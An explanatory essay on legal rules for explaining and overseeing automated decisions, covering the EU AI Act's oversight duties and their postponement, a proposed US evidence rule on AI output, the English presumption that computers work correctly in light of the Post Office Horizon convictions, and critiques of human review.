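An Austrian mobile phone company refused a contract worth 10 euros a month to a customer known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK not creditworthy enough. CK asked how the agency had reached this result. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, in a form CK can understand. Supplying a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but saying how far different data would have changed the result might. If the agency claims that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a data protection authority or court, which then decides how much CK may see.

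The court linked this explanation to the right to contest the decision. Suppose the agency tells CK that the result would have been positive after two years at the same address instead of one. CK can check the date of the last move, and an error there would invalidate the decision. If the date is right, the explanation helps much less, because the contract never began and so nobody can show that CK would have paid the bills.

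A detector's vendor could give the same sort of explanation by saying that an essay would have scored below the threshold if 12 of its sentences had used less predictable words. Even if this is true, a student who wrote those sentences could not use it, because this kind of explanation helps people catch errors in the data about them, and a detector's only data is the essay.

### Oversight under the AI Act

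Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

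These rules are stricter than Article 22, but they mostly concern what overseers are able to do and don't generally require anyone to check a particular result before acting on it. Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much, since general warnings had little effect in the experiments on AI advice.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires human checks on remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

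A second reviewer adds less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each accepts 20% of wrong matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. But a close lookalike may well fool both. If the second reviewer accepts 70% of the wrong matches that the first accepted, 14% get through. Adding a third or fourth reviewer isn't a safe remedy, since four experts agreed on the wrong man in the Madrid fingerprint case. Requiring two reviewers to agree also loses more of the right matches. If each independently rejects 10% of them, 1 − 0.9² = 19% are lost.

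The Act doesn't specify whether the second reviewer may know the first reviewer's decision. It allows EU or national law to waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, even though a wrong match can do the most harm in these areas.

### Which uses in education are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The first four rows of the table come from this list, and the last two are inferences from its wording.

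| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Deciding who is admitted to a school or university | Yes |
| Evaluating learning outcomes, which includes marking essays | Yes |
| Assessing what level of education a person should receive | Yes |
| Monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests | Yes |
| Running an AI-writing detector on a take-home essay | Unclear, because the list mentions only behaviour "during tests" |
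| Matching text by fingerprints | Probably not, because a program that only follows fixed rules is unlikely to count as AI under the Act |

A vendor could also rely on an exemption for systems that only prepare an assessment and don't materially influence the decision, as long as they don't profile people. SCHUFA made a similar argument and lost. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summer 2026 summary by the law firm Paul Weiss.

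Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. In a student's case, it could arguably do this by saying that a detector gave a score of 98% and that the panel found this convincing. The student would know how the panel used the score, but not whether the score was right.

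### Later dates

Articles 14 and 26 were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including education, biometrics and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed, even if the standards are still not ready.

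Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A university could therefore keep using essay-marking software from 2027 without the new duties. Vendors often retrain such software, and it isn't obvious whether that would count as a significant change. A separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities, and the original Act gave them until August 2030 to comply.

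Legal 500 describes the delay as covering Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in the ninth chapter, so on that reading it has applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines these is in the delayed part. A student who demanded an explanation today would probably be told that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

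The same amendments weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who use AI understood it sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. The stricter duty for people who oversee high-risk systems remains, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore still applies, while most of the AI Act's rules on oversight don't.

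### The witness who pressed the button

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's testimony must help the judge or jury, be based on sufficient facts, and apply reliable methods reliably to the case. An expert who uses AI has to meet this test too. But a police officer might run a face recognition search and testify to the result without being an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the committee, which drafts the evidence rules, worried about a witness who merely "pressed the button". Such a witness can't answer questions about how the system works, and nobody can cross-examine the software.

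The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Machine output would have to meet the Rule 702 test if a party offered it without an expert and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The rule would apply to a detector score but probably not to a similarity report, because nobody needs expertise to testify that two paragraphs are the same.

The committee revised the rule in May 2026 after public comments. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything "machine-generated", requires notice to the other side and normally requires an expert to explain how the system produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, other proof would be enough, such as convincing validation tests. A note to judges suggests what to look at:

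- whether testers have validated the system in circumstances similar to the case
- what records it keeps and what it deletes
- whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether the other side and independent evaluators have access to it

Houston's secret teacher scores would have done badly on the last two points.

The note also says that courts should usually exclude results nobody can explain, but that a party may overcome this problem with an expert who shows how developers trained the system and that its error rate is low. A court could therefore admit a result that no one can check in the particular case if the system as a whole has been validated. The note recommends that courts consider instructing jurors not to assume such a result is reliable just because a machine produced it.

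Commenters disagreed about whether a rule is needed. One witness searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both may be right, because the witness searched only for generative AI, while AI evidence also includes face recognition. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

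Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In June 2026, the committee's parent body sent it back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Experts invited to discuss it in October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In November, Overley wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the timetable in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) implies that no version could take effect for about three years.

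Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally bars witnesses from testifying about what another person told them. At present, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Bellin's proposal would exclude that testimony by default, but the hearsay rule has many exceptions, so courts could still admit some AI output. They would also have to decide what counts as AI. The committee thinks the rule is a poor fit because its usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination.

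### Computers presumed to work

In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Between 1984 and 1999, a party relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. This requirement was a weak check in practice. In 1993, the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted such evidence about a shop's tills from a store detective who was familiar with them but was not a computer expert.

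The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing the requirement, partly because it believed that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from wrong data. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, and the presumption took its place.

At about the same time, the Post Office began to install Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted them. Hundreds of sub-postmasters were wrongly convicted because of faults in the software, according to SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025).

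Horizon's errors were hard to recognise because a false shortfall looked the same as a theft, with less cash in the branch than the computer showed. A sub-postmaster could recount the cash, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that might reveal a fault. Defendants therefore had to challenge the computer with evidence that only their accuser could easily obtain. The Post Office later spent more than £100 million trying to prevent sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

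A computer can work correctly almost all the time and still be wrong in many of the cases that reach a court. Suppose 12,000 branches close their accounts every month, making 144,000 accounts a year. If a fault creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000 and theft causes a real one equally often, there will be about 14 false and 14 real shortfalls a year. Horizon would be right 99.99% of the time, but half of the accused would be innocent. Under the presumption, a court may consider how the computer usually performs, but it needs to know what caused the shortfall in the case before it.

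The presumption was only partly to blame for the Horizon convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Defendants could have used records of those problems to rebut the presumption. Without disclosure, the pre-1999 rule might not have protected them either, if a court had accepted a branch employee's word that the computer seemed to be working.

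The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in January 2025 and closed the consultation that April. The government does not seem to have responded, so the presumption apparently still applies in late 2026. In March 2026, the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, was asked about evidence from automated enforcement technology. She replied that the parties choose their evidence and the courts ensure that it is admissible, according to Hansard's *Automated Enforcement Technology* (2026), but an incorrect shortfall figure would also have been admissible.

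Deciding which computers a new rule should cover is difficult. New Law Journal's *Computers not flawless, says Law Society* (2025) reports that the ministry wanted to separate evidence that software generates from evidence that a device merely records, and that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked for clear definitions, regular reviews and disclosure. PROBabLE Futures, a group of legal researchers, told the ministry that both the old requirement and the presumption are outdated, because police now use systems that produce probabilities. Such a system can work as designed and still identify the wrong person, so a court learns little by asking whether it was working properly.

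The Home Office plans to let police nationwide use AI by 2027 to sort and summarise evidence for disclosure to the defence, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*. Some fraud cases involve more than four million documents, too many for any team to read quickly. If the software overlooks a file that would help the defence, nobody would notice unless the defence searched the same collection itself.

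### Review as a formality

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies make things worse by making faulty systems look safe. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who approved the result. Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it.

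Defenders of human review usually argue that it fails when organisations do it badly. A reviewer who understands the system, has enough time and may overrule it without being punished can catch many errors, and the AI Act's duties on competence, training, authority and support are meant to guarantee these conditions. The argument works well for results that a competent person can check. For example, *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules* (Keckley, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Tenth Circuit became the first US federal appeals court to adopt a rule on using AI to prepare filings, and that the rule requires human review of every submission. A lawyer can comply by looking up each cited ruling, and the court can easily find out if the lawyer didn't.

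Time is the weakest of these guarantees, because the Act sets no minimum. Suppose a university has 300 flagged essays and 50 hours of staff time. Staff could spend ten minutes rereading parts of each essay, but this would reveal almost nothing. Spending an hour with a student and their drafts could reveal a good deal, but staff would have time to do this for only 50 students. The other 250 would be protected only if the university dropped their cases.

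If there are no drafts and the student's answers are inconclusive, a conscientious reviewer can check the decision little better than a careless one, even with unlimited time.

Organisations can test whether their reviewers can tell correct machine decisions from wrong ones. Airport security systems insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A university could give its reviewers flagged essays whose origin it knows, some written by students under supervision and others by a chatbot. If the reviewers upheld 90% of the false flags and 95% of the correct ones, their approval would multiply the odds that a flag is correct by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.
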